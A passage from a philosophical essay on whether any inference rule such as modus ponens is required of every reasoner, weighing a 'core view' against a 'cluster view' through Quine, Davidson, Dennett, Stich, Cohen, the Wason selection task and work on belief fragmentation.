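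The reply from Boghossian that matters most for the cluster view is that there may be more than one way to master a concept. Perhaps anyone who understands a word must accept one of several clusters of statements or inferences, but need not accept any particular one. He compares this to John Searle's view of proper names, on which a speaker must associate some cluster of descriptions with a name but need not associate any particular description with it. Williamson had dismissed the suggestion because it would not show that any one of the statements is knowable a priori. Boghossian answers that a statement could be a priori for the people whose understanding depends on it.

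On this proposal, *if* has the structure that Cherniak claims for belief. The villager could understand it through modus tollens, and someone else through modus ponens. *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?* also argues that understanding and assent are connected as a whole rather than one statement at a time. In *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*, Rattan and Wikforss think that Williamson's arguments defeat only the most demanding accounts of the connection. So even philosophers who reject Williamson's conclusion need not accept line 2 of the argument for the core view.

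### What the argument would prove

Suppose that line 2 is true after all. Let H(x, if) mean that x has the concept *if*, and let mp stand for modus ponens. The argument would then show that:

- □∀x ((A(x) ∧ H(x, if)) → C(x, mp))

This requires modus ponens only of agents that have *if*. To get the core view, its defender also needs:

- □∀x (A(x) → H(x, if))

Neither Peacocke's nor Boghossian's conditions support this second claim. The same gap appears with conjunction elimination for "and" and universal instantiation for "all". Disjunctive syllogism and modus tollens are less central, because textbooks usually derive them from other rules instead of using them to fix the meaning of "or" or "if". So an agent could satisfy Besson's rules for "if" but be unable to use modus tollens.

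If understanding *if* requires using modus ponens, the cluster view still holds as its two formulas state it, provided that an agent can do without *if*. Such an agent could not make inferences by modus ponens. But the view would lose its more striking consequence, that an agent could believe both premises of a modus ponens inference, have them in mind together and have a use for the conclusion, yet be unable to draw it.

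### Could an agent do without "if"?

An agent might use "or" instead of "if". It could believe that either it is not raining or the dam will break, see the rain, and conclude by disjunctive syllogism that the dam will break. If McGee is right about English, this agent does not have the ordinary concept *if*. It would miss that concept on a dry day, when it would accept "either it is not raining or the dam will break" just because it was not raining, and so could not infer from that belief what rain would do. But it could still act on its beliefs and run when the rain came.

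Other agents might need no general statement. Valaris describes Alma, who infers "the roses are coloured" from "the roses are red". She does not need "if the roses are red, they are coloured" as a premise. Carroll's regress shows that not every inference can depend on another premise of that kind. A creature could infer "the dam will break" from "it is raining" in the same way. The creature could not wonder whether the dam would break if it rained, or learn from an engineer that the dam would, but on Cherniak's account it could have beliefs about rain and the dam.

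A defender of the core view may answer that such a creature must have some form of *if* to choose what to do. When it runs to reach safety, it seems to believe that if it runs, it will be safe. This is a serious objection, since acting on beliefs and desires seems to require some grasp of what actions lead to. But the creature might be able to connect running with safety and still be unable to connect rain with the dam, or any other two things that are not an action and its result. If we count this narrow ability as a grasp of *if*, it becomes more plausible that every agent has *if*, but much less plausible that everyone who has it can use modus ponens.

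## Does understanding others require one standard of logic?

Even if an agent could do without "if", a defender of the core view can look for compulsory inferences among those we must attribute to others to understand them. Suppose a linguist goes to live among people whose language no outsider has learned. She can only observe what they do and which sentences they accept or reject. She can't tell what their sentences mean until she knows what they believe, and vice versa. The principle of charity lets her start by assuming that they are largely rational and that most of their beliefs are true. If nobody could understand a speaker without crediting them with certain inferences, those inferences might be compulsory for everyone who reasons.

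The same debate also concerns whether one standard decides who reasons *well*. The core view and the cluster view are about a different question, which is who counts as a reasoner. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether two people are playing chess, but not how well they play. Someone might think that classical logic is the right standard for judging everyone's reasoning, and also that a person can reason without having mastered any particular rule of it. An argument about good reasoning is therefore relevant to either view only if something connects the two questions.

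### Quine's test for "and"

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine argued that a translation on which speakers deny obvious logic is a bad translation. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, quote his maxim that "fair translation preserves logical laws". His reason has to do with how a translator identifies logical words in the first place. Suppose the linguist suspects that "mip" means "and" and that "ko" means "not". She can test this by offering the speakers sentences:

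- If "mip" means "and", people should accept "A mip B" when they accept A and accept B.
- If "ko" means "not", putting it in front of a short sentence that people accept should give one that they reject, and the other way round.

Suppose a translator reports that some speakers believe it is both raining and not raining, because they accept "raining mip ko raining". If "mip" means "and", they should accept both "raining" and "ko raining", but nobody should accept both if "ko" means "not". So the report counts against the translations it relies on. Quine thought that, beyond a certain point, a bad translation is more likely than a silly speaker.

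The test for "and" comes close to requiring conjunction elimination. A speaker who accepted "cold mip wet" but regularly refused to accept "cold" would give the linguist a reason not to translate "mip" as "and". But this shows only what a word must do to mean "and". It gives no reason to think every language has such a word, and it does not apply to agents without a language. Quine also thought that tests of this kind could not settle the translation of "all", so the argument gives even less support to the view that universal instantiation is compulsory.

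### Davidson's gun and Dennett's mouse

Davidson applied charity to belief in general. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), he considers someone who wonders whether a gun is loaded. This person must have many beliefs, such as that a gun is a weapon and a fairly lasting physical object. Without them, there would be no reason to say that the person was wondering about a gun. In Davidson's view, an interpreter who finds too little truth and coherence in a speaker has not found any beliefs in that speaker.

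Yet Davidson declines to list the beliefs that someone must have to wonder about the gun. The person needs a great many connected beliefs, but no particular set is required. The cluster view describes logical ability in the same way, though Davidson sets a higher minimum. He thought that some principles of rationality apply to everyone who has beliefs, but his argument about the gun does not identify an inference that everyone must be able to make.

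In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) seems to argue directly for one standard of logic. A mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, and anyone can predict that it will go toward the cheese. Dennett attributes two beliefs to the mouse: there is a cat to the left, and if there is a cat to the left, it had better not go left. The prediction depends on the mouse drawing the conclusion, so he says that the mouse follows modus ponens. As in Cherniak's dam example, we could predict nothing from the attributed beliefs if the mouse drew no such conclusions.

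But Dennett also points out that an observer can leave out the "if" belief and instead credit the mouse with a rule that leads directly from "there is a cat to the left" to "I had better not go left". Both descriptions give the same prediction, but in the second the mouse does not use modus ponens. Successful prediction therefore requires the mouse to draw the conclusion, but not to use modus ponens to reach it.

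Dennett describes a creature that uses modus ponens for some subjects and not for others. He drops modus ponens from its description and credits it with a separate rule for each subject on which it draws the conclusion. With ten subjects, including food, weather and predators, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, but one reliable test on each subject would identify the right one. Dennett warns that prediction becomes more cumbersome with each imperfection, until the observer stops assuming rationality and predicts behaviour from how the creature is built. That is a reason to expect a limit on how many gaps a believer can have, but it does not make modus ponens special, since gaps in modus tollens would cause the same trouble.

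Dennett's starting assumption is much stronger than Davidson's. Stich (2011) quotes three rough principles from Dennett in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981: a system has the beliefs it ought to have given its senses, needs and history, it has the desires it ought to have given its biological needs, and it does what would be rational given those beliefs and desires. These principles assume ideal rationality, although Dennett accepts that every actual system falls short of it.

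### A bridgehead and a protologic

Writing on anthropology in the late 1960s, Martin Hollis and Steven Lukes argued for a fixed core of logic. Hollis thought that a translator needs a "bridgehead", a set of sentences about things in plain view, such as a cow in a field. To translate these, she assumes that the speakers see what she sees, mostly say true things about it, and reason by the same basic rules as she does. She can then move on to myths and rituals, where she can't expect to agree with the speakers. Hollis argued that she could not discover that her assumptions were false, because any evidence against them would come from translations that already relied on them. Lukes argued that any people with a language must share some basic logic with everyone else, including the idea of negation and the law of non-contradiction.

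The sociologists Barry Barnes and David Bloor later objected that children learn their first language without translating it from another. An adult could learn a language the same way by living with its speakers for long enough. This is a good objection to the claim that understanding must begin with translation. But to learn the language from adults' examples, the child may still need to find some of the same inferences natural as they do.

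Robert Hanna argues for a core that does not depend on translation. According to *Rationality and Logic* (2006), all rational humans have an innate capacity for logic that contains a single "protologic". People use it to construct classical logic and all its rivals, but it is not identical to any of them. One of Hanna's reasons is that nobody can explain or justify a system of logic without already using some logic. Like Kripke's similar claim about choosing a system, this does not show that everyone needs the same logic. Hanna's claim that the protologic is innate could close that gap for humans, but it would not show what other possible agents must have.

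| Philosopher | What everyone must have | Type of standard |
|---|---|---|
| Quine | Obvious logic, for words that pass the tests for "and", "or" and "not" | Fixed core |
| Hollis and Lukes | Basic rules of logic, and agreement about things in plain view | Fixed core |
| Hanna | The protologic, for all rational humans | Fixed core |
| Davidson | Mostly true and coherent beliefs, with no list of which | Large but unspecified amount |
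| Dennett | Ideal rationality, with allowances for actual flaws | Perfect rationality, as a presumption |

### Can people understand one another without a shared core?

Even if understanding someone requires sharing some of their inferences, it does not follow that there is a core of inferences everyone must share. Suppose three people each have two rules.

| Person | Modus ponens | Modus tollens | Disjunctive syllogism |
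|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cleo | Yes | No | Yes |

Ana and Ben share modus tollens, Ben and Cleo share disjunctive syllogism, and Ana and Cleo share modus ponens. Each pair has a foothold, but no rule belongs to all three. With x and y standing for agents, and C(x, i) meaning as before that x can make inferences of form i, the first of these claims does not imply the second:

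- ∀x∀y∃i (C(x, i) ∧ C(y, i))
- ∃i∀x C(x, i)

Hollis could reply that two people need to share far more than one rule to understand each other. But if the rules are independent, requiring much more overlap does not produce a core either. Suppose there are a hundred independent rules and every agent has at least ninety of them. Any two agents then share at least 90 + 90 − 100 = 80 rules, yet each rule may still be missing from some agent. If agents can derive some rules from others, a requirement of this kind might produce a core, as it did with the five rules.

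An interpreter may also be able to recognise a rule without following it. A teacher can work out that a pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, and then predict the pupil's wrong answers, without subtracting that way herself.

The translation argument also needs a premise linking whether an interpreter can understand a speaker to whether the speaker reasons. If the linguist cannot make sense of someone, that person may not reason, or may reason in a way she cannot follow. Davidson accepted such a premise because he could make no sense of a language that nobody could translate into ours. Without this premise, the argument could show at most which reasoners humans can understand.

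### Translating people as illogical

Thagard and Nisbett separate five strengths of charity:

1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not favour the interpretation that they are irrational.
3. Do not judge people irrational without an empirically justified account of what they are doing instead.
4. Judge people irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
5. Never judge people irrational.

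They accept the third and reject the fourth and fifth. Suppose the linguist finds that "mip" and "ko" behave like "and" and "not" in thousands of conversations, but then a few speakers accept a contradiction about one religious subject. Quine's approach favours revising the translation. They think it is just as reasonable to keep the translation and conclude that the speakers contradict themselves about that subject.

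One of their examples comes from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard's work on the Nuer of East Africa, as the philosopher John Kekes interprets it. The Nuer say that swamp light is spirit but deny that spirit is swamp light. If "is" means "is the same thing as", this is a contradiction. But the example depends heavily on how one reads "is", since a person can say without being illogical that ice is water but water is not ice.

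Ernest Gellner gives another example, the holy men called *agurram* among the Berbers of central Morocco. People believe God chooses these men, but they are actually chosen by the tribesmen who use their services. Gellner thinks a charitable interpreter would miss how this concept works in society. He may be right, but a false belief about who chooses the holy men is not by itself a contradiction.

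Thagard and Nisbett expect critics to say that anthropologists have misunderstood the people they study, so they also offer an example from European philosophy. Hegel wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. The context shows that he was deliberately challenging the principle of contradiction, and he used the German words for "and" and "not" in familiar ways. A translator who made the sentence consistent would therefore misrepresent his view.

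Quine pointed out that in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so someone who accepts one contradiction might seem committed to every statement. Thagard and Nisbett answer that logic permits these conclusions but does not compel anyone to draw them. People also seem to store beliefs in separate groups, so a contradiction about one subject need not affect beliefs about others. Smith's beliefs about matches were separated in this way.

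Hegel's sentence is good evidence against the strictest forms of charity, but it gives little support to the cluster view, because a person can accept a contradiction without lacking an inference. Someone who accepts "it is here and it is not here" may still be able to infer "it is here".

The third principle is more useful to the cluster view because it allows an interpreter to find that an inference is missing. Someone studying the villager below the dam could conclude that she lacks modus ponens if the evidence also showed what she does instead, such as relying on modus tollens. An interpreter who followed the fifth principle would have to explain every conclusion she missed by revising their account of what she believes, wants or means. No observation could then show that she lacks a rule, so never finding anyone who lacks it would not be evidence that everyone has it.

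### Predicting people by their mistakes

Dennett predicts that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He thinks the same prediction would hold for any Martians we could talk to, because it rests on the assumption of rationality rather than on human psychology. Predicting answers this way works very well for easy sums.

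Assuming perfect rationality works less well for another question that Thagard and Nisbett describe. One hospital has about 15 births a day and another about 45. Which is more likely to have an unusual proportion of boys on a given day? If boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60% of the babies will be boys on about 15% of days at the smaller hospital and about 7% of days at the larger one. But people in the experiment thought that unusual proportions were equally likely at both. An observer who assumed perfect rationality would wrongly expect them to choose the smaller hospital, whereas one who knew that people neglect sample size would predict their actual answer. That second observer could still attribute ordinary beliefs about hospitals and babies to them.

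Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, uses errors of this kind against Dennett. In one experiment, participants read personality descriptions. When the person described seemed likely to be a Republican but unlikely to be a lawyer, participants judged it more probable that the person was a Republican lawyer than a lawyer. Every Republican lawyer is a lawyer, so this judgment cannot be right. Yet nobody has trouble saying what these participants believe. Stich objects that, on Dennett's account, a description of someone as having inconsistent beliefs should be unstable or incoherent, and it plainly is not.

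He proposes that when we say what someone believes, we presuppose that they are similar to us in relevant ways. We can easily describe mistakes we can imagine making and have trouble only with those we can't, which explains why a blatant contradiction makes us suspect a bad translation. The philosopher Richard Grandy had proposed a related idea in 1973, the principle of humanity, which says that an interpreter should look for connections between beliefs, desires and the world that resemble the interpreter's own.

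Similarity usually has a cluster structure, since two people can resemble each other without sharing any particular feature, but the similarity needed to understand others may not. Most people can imagine getting the question about lawyers wrong. Few can imagine being unable to conclude that it is cold while believing, and having in mind, that it is cold and wet. Perhaps others must be capable of conjunction elimination to be similar enough to us. In that case, *humans* could attribute beliefs only to those who have this ability. Interpreters with different minds might attribute beliefs to other creatures, and might be unable to attribute any to us. So similarity gives no single standard for all reasoners unless human interpreters have some special authority.

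In a paper on Stich in ProtoSociology's *Rationality II & III* (1997), Roger Gibson proposes that attributing beliefs requires psychological plausibility, smooth communication or both, instead of rationality. Suppose a gambler has thrown a die ten times without a six and says that a six is now "due". A translator who knows how people think about dice should take him to mean that a six has become more likely. Translating "due" as "exactly as likely as before" would make him more rational, but it would obviously be a worse translation. What is plausible depends on the creature's psychology, so Gibson's proposal gives no reason to suppose that any particular inference is compulsory for everyone.

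### Does natural selection impose one standard?

Dennett also argued that we should expect Martians to be rational. In Stich's reconstruction of the argument, true beliefs usually help an organism to survive, so natural selection favours ways of reasoning that generally produce true beliefs. Such ways of reasoning are rational, so natural selection favours rational ones.

Stich rejects the first step. John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After one episode the rats avoided that flavour, and other laboratories found the same effect when the illness came up to twelve hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage or the size of the pellets. A rat behaves as if it believes that anything with that taste will make it very ill. This is false in the laboratory, and Stich suspects that it is usually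 false in the wild too, where many illnesses do not come from food.

Such a strategy can still be useful. Suppose a rat becomes ill ten times after eating something new, and the food was to blame only twice. If the rat loses one unit of nourishment by avoiding a food and a hundred by eating poison again, it loses 10 units by avoiding all ten foods and 200 by eating them all again. Selection would favour avoidance, even though "this food made me ill" would be false eight times out of ten.

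A defender of Dennett could say that the rat has no such belief and is sensibly playing safe. That would make the rat rational, but it would also separate sensible behaviour from producing true beliefs, and the first step of the argument depends on connecting them. Thagard and Nisbett grant that natural selection probably gave humans a good deal of logic, but they doubt that hunting and gathering required all of it. Even if selection had given every animal on Earth modus ponens, an agent without it would still be possible.

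### How much irrationality can a believer have?

In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stich rejects both perfect rationality and the fixed bridgehead as conditions for having beliefs, but he concedes that believers must be minimally rational. This is close to the position Cherniak reached by ruling out "none" and "all". John Biro and Kirk Ludwig answered that there are more than minimal a priori limits on how irrational a thinker can be.

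Davidson's gun example suggests one way to argue for a higher minimum. If someone can wonder whether a gun is loaded only by having many connected beliefs, and those beliefs must cohere, then an agent may need more than a very few inferences. But a higher minimum need not include any particular inference. An agent might need any ninety of a hundred rules, for example, without needing any specific one. Biro and Ludwig's conclusion would therefore conflict with Stich's view without committing them to the core view.

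In *Must Reasons be Rational?*, Levin (1988) considers what a creature's beliefs and desires must be like for its reasons to explain its behaviour. Levin denies that the creature has to follow logic and decision theory, or even principles that generally get things right. Nor does it have to use principles similar to ours, so Levin rejects both Dennett's ideal and Stich's alternative. Levin proposes considerably weaker conditions and argues that they are enough to describe the creature and explain what it does.

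We might be able to understand an agent whose reasoning has little in common with human reasoning. For example, an invented creature might never use modus ponens, but infer "p" whenever it accepts "if p then q" and "q". It believes that if it rains, the dam will break. When it sees a broken dam in dry weather, it concludes that it is raining and brings in the washing. This inference is invalid, and it will often lead to false conclusions where dams break for many reasons. But anyone who knows the pattern can explain why the creature brought in the washing. The explanation still relies on some sensible reasoning, because the creature must connect rain with wet washing and act to keep it dry. So an agent could use very strange principles and still meet Cherniak's condition.

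A different threat to charity comes from parts of the mind that work independently. Joel Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, argues that a mental module could be so irrational that charity would not apply to it. A defender of charity might reply that the principle applies to the whole person, whose other beliefs may be coherent. This reply would be harder to give if the module had beliefs of its own.

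Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, reject even the minimum Stich concedes. They argue mainly against the philosopher David Lewis, who thought "belief" gets its meaning from the everyday theory people use to explain one another's behaviour. That theory credits people with a "modicum of rationality", so on Lewis's view nobody could have beliefs without being at least that rational, with some exceptions for unusual members of a normally rational population.

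Actual delusions do not refute Lewis. People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a husband or wife. Some act on this belief by becoming upset or hostile, but many seem content to live with the supposed impostor. A patient with Cotard delusion, who believed he was dead, visited South Africa and reasoned that since it was hot and he was dead, he must be in hell. His belief was absurd, but he reasoned from it in an understandable way.

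Smithies and colleagues then turn from actual cases to imagined ones. The first is a patient who feels utterly convinced of a delusion, but whose conviction has no sensible connection with evidence, reasoning, speech or action. The next is someone whose beliefs are all like this, and the last is a whole species of such people. Smithies and colleagues hold that a disposition to feel convinced is enough for belief, and they see no principled point in this series at which the beliefs would disappear. If this is right, a believer might be unable to make any inference.

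The argument will persuade only those who already think, as the assent theory holds, that a feeling of conviction is enough for belief. Someone who thinks belief must be able to guide action will say that the patient has lost the belief and kept the feeling. A defender of the cluster view need not settle this, because the view is that every agent must make some inferences, and an agent acts on its beliefs. The people in the final step do not act on theirs, so they might be believers without being agents. The cluster view could therefore still be true even if belief requires no rationality.

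### Who reasons well?

Under perfect charity, anyone who counted as a reasoner would reason well. Thagard and Nisbett object that this would leave no room for criticism or improvement. The best available methods of inference have improved greatly over the past four centuries, while English grammar has not. People can also learn to reason better about statistics. Neither improvement would make sense if interpreting people correctly meant finding that they already reasoned as they should. Thagard and Nisbett judge everyone by the best standards available at the time, and they expect those standards to change.

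Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, asks how to choose between different ways of reasoning. Most people think one language is about as good as another, but few think this about ways of forming beliefs. If cultures or individuals reason very differently, we need to explain what makes one way better.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that logical rules and particular inferences need no justification beyond agreement with each other. People give up a rule if it leads to inferences they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls called the resulting agreement reflective equilibrium.

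Stich objects that bad rules can pass this test. Many people think that each throw of the dice that isn't a seven makes a seven more likely on the next throw. They accept this principle when they hear it stated, and it matches how they bet. Some nineteenth-century logic textbooks endorsed versions of it. On Goodman's account these gamblers would be justified, but hardly anyone wants to say that they are. One could instead rely on the considered judgments of experts, as Stich and Nisbett once suggested, but that requires a way to decide who the experts are.

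Stich later defended a form of pluralism on which the best way for a person to reason is the one most likely to lead to what that person values. Since people value different things and live in different circumstances, different ways of reasoning could be best for them. Stich therefore denied that one standard decides who reasons well. His view is still compatible with a core of shared inferences, because every good way of reasoning might include modus ponens.

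Lukes thought that some standards of rationality are universal, because no people could have a language without them. He thought that others, such as what a society accepts as a good reason for a religious belief, depend on context. On his view, anyone who counts as a reasoner must meet the same standard, but the standards for reasoning well can vary.

A creature could even reason well without having beliefs in the ordinary sense. Stich uses "cognitive states" for any mental states that store information about the world, so he can compare human reasoning with that of animals, young children and very unfamiliar people without deciding whether all of them have beliefs. If we attribute beliefs to creatures based on how similar they are to us, a creature might be too different for the word "belief" to fit and still be better than we are at finding the truth.

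## When does a missed inference show a missing ability?

One missed inference is weak evidence that someone lacks a rule of inference. If the villager below the dam sees the rain and stays where she is, she may be unable to use modus ponens, but she may also have forgotten about the dam or misunderstood the engineer.

An agent may also miss an inference for lack of time. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) gives an example in which Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a difficult logic problem by noon, which is seconds away. Experienced logicians take hours to solve the problem, so if Watson failed, we would learn almost nothing about which rules he can use.

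| Cause of the miss | Example | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The ability is absent | The villager has both beliefs in mind and cannot conclude that the dam will break | She misses the same kind of conclusion about other subjects, with the premises in front of her and plenty of time |
| The premises never came together | Jones proves that a = b and that b = c at different stages of a long derivation | Jones sees that a = c as soon as someone puts the two results side by side |
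| The reasoner understood the words differently | The villager thinks the engineer meant heavy rain, and it is only drizzling | She runs when the rain gets heavier |
| Time or memory ran out | Watson has a few seconds for a problem that takes hours | He solves it when he has a free afternoon and some paper |

### Competence and performance

Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky distinguish a speaker's competence from performance. Competence is the set of grammatical rules the speaker has internalised, usually without being able to state them. Performance is what the speaker says, which also depends on memory, attention and slips of the tongue. A tired speaker may produce an ungrammatical sentence and still know the grammar.

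L. Jonathan Cohen applied this distinction to reasoning in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981). He was answering psychologists who thought their experiments showed that people reason badly. The best-known experiment is Peter Wason's selection task. *Rationality Disputes* (Rysiew 2008) describes a version with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, a consonant, 4 and 5. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other.

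The answer is E and 4, because a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. Most people choose E and 5, although nothing behind the 5 could break it. Stich describes a similar experiment, with circles instead of letters and numbers, in which only 5 of 128 university students got the answer right. Rysiew comments that people seem either not to grasp modus tollens or not to apply it correctly, but only a failure to grasp it would mean they lack an ability.

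Cohen's argument that such results could never show human competence to be faulty goes roughly like this:

1. A theory of how people ought to reason has to rest on people's intuitions about which particular inferences are right. It idealises these intuitions and can ignore scattered exceptions.
2. A psychological theory of competence describes people's ability to have such intuitions under ideal conditions. It rests on the same intuitions and idealises them in the same way.
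3. So the two theories match.
4. So normal people have the competence they ought to have, and their mistakes are errors of performance.

Stich's main objection is that people may differ as much in their reasoning competence as French and Korean speakers do in their linguistic competence. Cohen's method would then produce several theories of good reasoning, with no way to choose between them. If each person's own competence were right for that person, some stupid inferences would count as good ones. If we followed the majority instead, any mistake that was common enough would count as good reasoning. Stich concludes that we can find out only by observation whether people's competences differ.

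Edward Stein, in *Without Good Reason*, likewise concludes that whether humans are rational is an empirical question. Rysiew reports that Stein, like Stich and Nisbett, would let experts' judgments set the standard for good reasoning. Ordinary competence might then fall short of that standard, and step 3 would fail.

Even if Cohen were right, a particular person could lack modus tollens. His theory leaves out scattered exceptions, so it could leave out this person's intuitions too. It also cannot show what every possible agent must be able to do, because it covers only normal human beings.

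Cohen's defenders can point out that people often recognise their mistakes when someone explains them, which suggests that they already knew the rule. Rysiew answers that education may have taught them the rule. *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification* (Dawes, 2000) gives Cohen's side better support. People are poor at producing logical conclusions but very good at telling rational conclusions from irrational ones. If their minds worked on principles unrelated to logic, they should be bad at both. Dawes suggests that they often go wrong because they start from an incomplete version of the problem. So a test that only asks people to produce conclusions may underestimate their logical ability.

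### How to explain away any failure

Suppose the villager fails to conclude that the dam will break, and a defender of her competence says she was tired. She sleeps well and fails again, so the defender says dams make her anxious. She then fails to make the same kind of inference about trumpets and landlords, and the defender says she was bored. If the defender can always find another excuse, no failure can show that she lacks modus ponens, even though her successes still show that she has it. We could then never discover that anyone lacked a rule, even if many people did.

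Appealing to ideal conditions can also lead us to credit a system with an ability it lacks. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* (2025) discusses a simple machine imagined by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. The machine takes two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. These two results determine whether the sum is odd or even, but nothing combines them, so none of the machine's outputs depends on the answer. Adding a third component to combine them would give the machine a new ability, so it would be a mistake to say that the machine could already do this and only needed better conditions.

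The same paper describes a second machine, which tests whether one formula follows from another by transforming the first until it matches the second or time runs out. It can get from A to B and from B to C, but it runs out of time before it gets from A to C. It would succeed with more time, so its limit is one of performance. Stalnaker's machine has a limit of competence, because no amount of time would help it.

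A performance explanation should therefore name an obstacle and predict what will happen without it. If the villager was only tired, she should succeed after a good night's sleep. Tiredness should also have affected her other reasoning. If she used modus tollens and disjunctive syllogism well on equally long sentences that evening, it is hard to see why tiredness would have stopped only modus ponens.

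Repeating the test also helps distinguish a slip from a missing ability. Suppose that someone who has modus ponens slips on one easy question in ten. If the slips are independent, the chance of missing five in a row is one in 100,000. But a night of poor sleep could cause all five misses, so the questions should be spread over different days.

A review of Stein's book in Times Higher Education warns that Stein may be too ready to treat systematic errors as evidence that people are built to be irrational, when they may only tend to depart from good reasoning in particular contexts. The reviewer suggests that the simplest explanation may always include a background of rationality, because the rules of good reasoning are simpler than the patterns of error. That is plausible for a scattered collection of errors. But "she has every rule except modus ponens" is also a simple description of an agent,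 and it may predict her behavior better than a long list of obstacles.

### Did people misunderstand the cards?

Perhaps people in the selection task reason well about a different question. We can check this by working out the right answer on each reading. One possible misreading does not explain why most people choose only two cards. If they took "if there is a vowel, there is an odd number" to mean also that if there is an odd number, there is a vowel, any of the four cards could break the rule, so they should turn over all four.

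Someone who thought the task was to look for cards that *fit* the rule would have good reason to choose E and 5. A follow-up that Stich reports counts against this explanation, at least for some people. In the version with circles, the rule was that any card with a circle on its left half has one on its right half. Some participants had said that they needed to uncover only the card with a circle showing on the left. The experimenters also uncovered the left half of a card that had no circle on the right, and found a circle. Many of these participants agreed that this card made the rule false, so they evidently knew what would break it, yet they still insisted that they had not needed to see the card.

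They might still have modus tollens. The selection task also requires people to think of what might be on the hidden side and to see why it matters, and the students could have failed at either. Performance also depends on what the rule is about. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people chose correctly. This shows that people can solve a problem of this form, but unless the same people tried both versions, it doesn't show that each student who failed with circles could have solved it with envelopes.

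### Beliefs in different files

Cherniak uses the psychology of memory to explain why people miss obvious conclusions. Psychologists estimate that a person can actively think about only about six items at a time, and that these fade in less than half a minute unless the person rehearses them. The person's other beliefs are in long-term memory, and they cannot serve as premises or affect what the person does until they return to active memory.

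Long-term memory is organised by subject, so related beliefs may be hard to bring together if they are stored under different subjects. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds leave clear spots in cultures of bacteria. They also knew that a clear spot means bacteria are not growing there. Yet they did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria from growing. According to Cherniak, they seem to have stored the first belief with practical advice about contamination and the second with microbiological theory.

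The benefit of storing beliefs in separate files outweighs the drawback. Suppose a person has 100,000 beliefs and can compare a thousand pairs a second. Comparing all of the roughly five billion pairs would take about 58 days. If the beliefs are in a thousand files of a hundred each, the person can compare every pair in one file in about five seconds. But only about one pair in a thousand is in the same file, so a reasoner with every rule of logic would still miss a great many conclusions.

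Missing a conclusion is much more surprising when both premises are in active memory. Suppose the trumpet player from *Minimal Rationality* is playing while thinking about the landlord's dislike of the trumpet, and still cannot conclude that the landlord will be angry. Cherniak calls this "at best a special aberrant case". He therefore holds active beliefs to a stricter standard than stored ones.

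This difference applies to any creature whose stored beliefs are inactive, not only to humans. Such a creature can draw conclusions and remove inconsistencies only among its active beliefs. If its reasoning with these were no better than the minimum required for having beliefs, its stored beliefs would fall below that minimum, because nothing else could make up for the contradictions and missed conclusions that build up among them.

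Cherniak's account also suggests a test. The psychologist W. J. McGuire studied what he called the Socratic effect, in which people's beliefs become more consistent after someone merely asks them to state related ones. An observer could likewise ask the villager what she believes about the rain and the dam before asking what will happen.

Cherniak makes it hard to show that someone lacks an inference. Suppose someone reminds Jones that he has proved both a = b and b = c, and Jones still says he cannot see that a = c. Cherniak thinks we would typically decide that Jones was being insincere, or that he did not have both results in mind, perhaps because he had not understood the question. If we always explained the failure in one of these ways, we could never identify someone who had both premises in mind but lacked the inference, even though the cluster view says such a person is possible.

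An observer therefore needs some other sign that both premises are active. The villager could provide one by using each premise in a different inference. She might conclude from the rain that her washing will get wet. When asked to suppose that the dam holds all week, she might conclude that it cannot rain that week. If she does both within a few seconds and still cannot say what the rain will do to the dam, the observer has little reason to think that either belief was inactive.

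### Information that serves one task but not another

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe limits on what information people can use, but make no claims about how memory works. They compare a phone book sorted by name with one sorted by number. Both contain the same listings, but only the second makes it easy to find out whose number 545-3899 is.

People can also remember a fact for one task but not for another. Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. He can say where she lives if someone gives him her name, but he cannot remember her name if someone asks who lives in 23-H. Elga and Rayo describe him with an access table, which lists what information he can use for each task.

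| Task | What Jack can use |
|---|---|
| Give the apartment for a name | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| Give the name for an apartment | Nothing relevant |

If we simply say that Jack believes Ogden lives in 23-H, we will wrongly predict that he can do both tasks, and if we deny it, we will wrongly predict that he can do neither. His beliefs are fragmented, since the information he can use depends on the task.

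The tasks can also differ in the response they require. One patient with damaged vision could not say how a slot was angled, or hold a card to match it. But when asked to put the card through the slot, she turned it correctly at once. Anyone who relied on what she said would have concluded that she had no information about the angle.

Fragmentation differs from lacking a rule because a fragmented agent can use the information for at least one task. If the villager's beliefs about rain and the dam make her run when it rains, she has drawn the conclusion in some form, even if she cannot answer a question about the dam. By contrast, Stalnaker's machine never produces an output that depends on whether the sum is odd or even.

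In their 2021 paper, Elga and Rayo apply the idea to logic. An agent attends to different sentences at different times, and a competent agent can use the obvious logical relations among the sentences it is attending to. It does not have to see every consequence at once, so only the table as a whole shows its competence. An agent that lacked a simple rule would miss obvious relations even among the sentences it was attending to.

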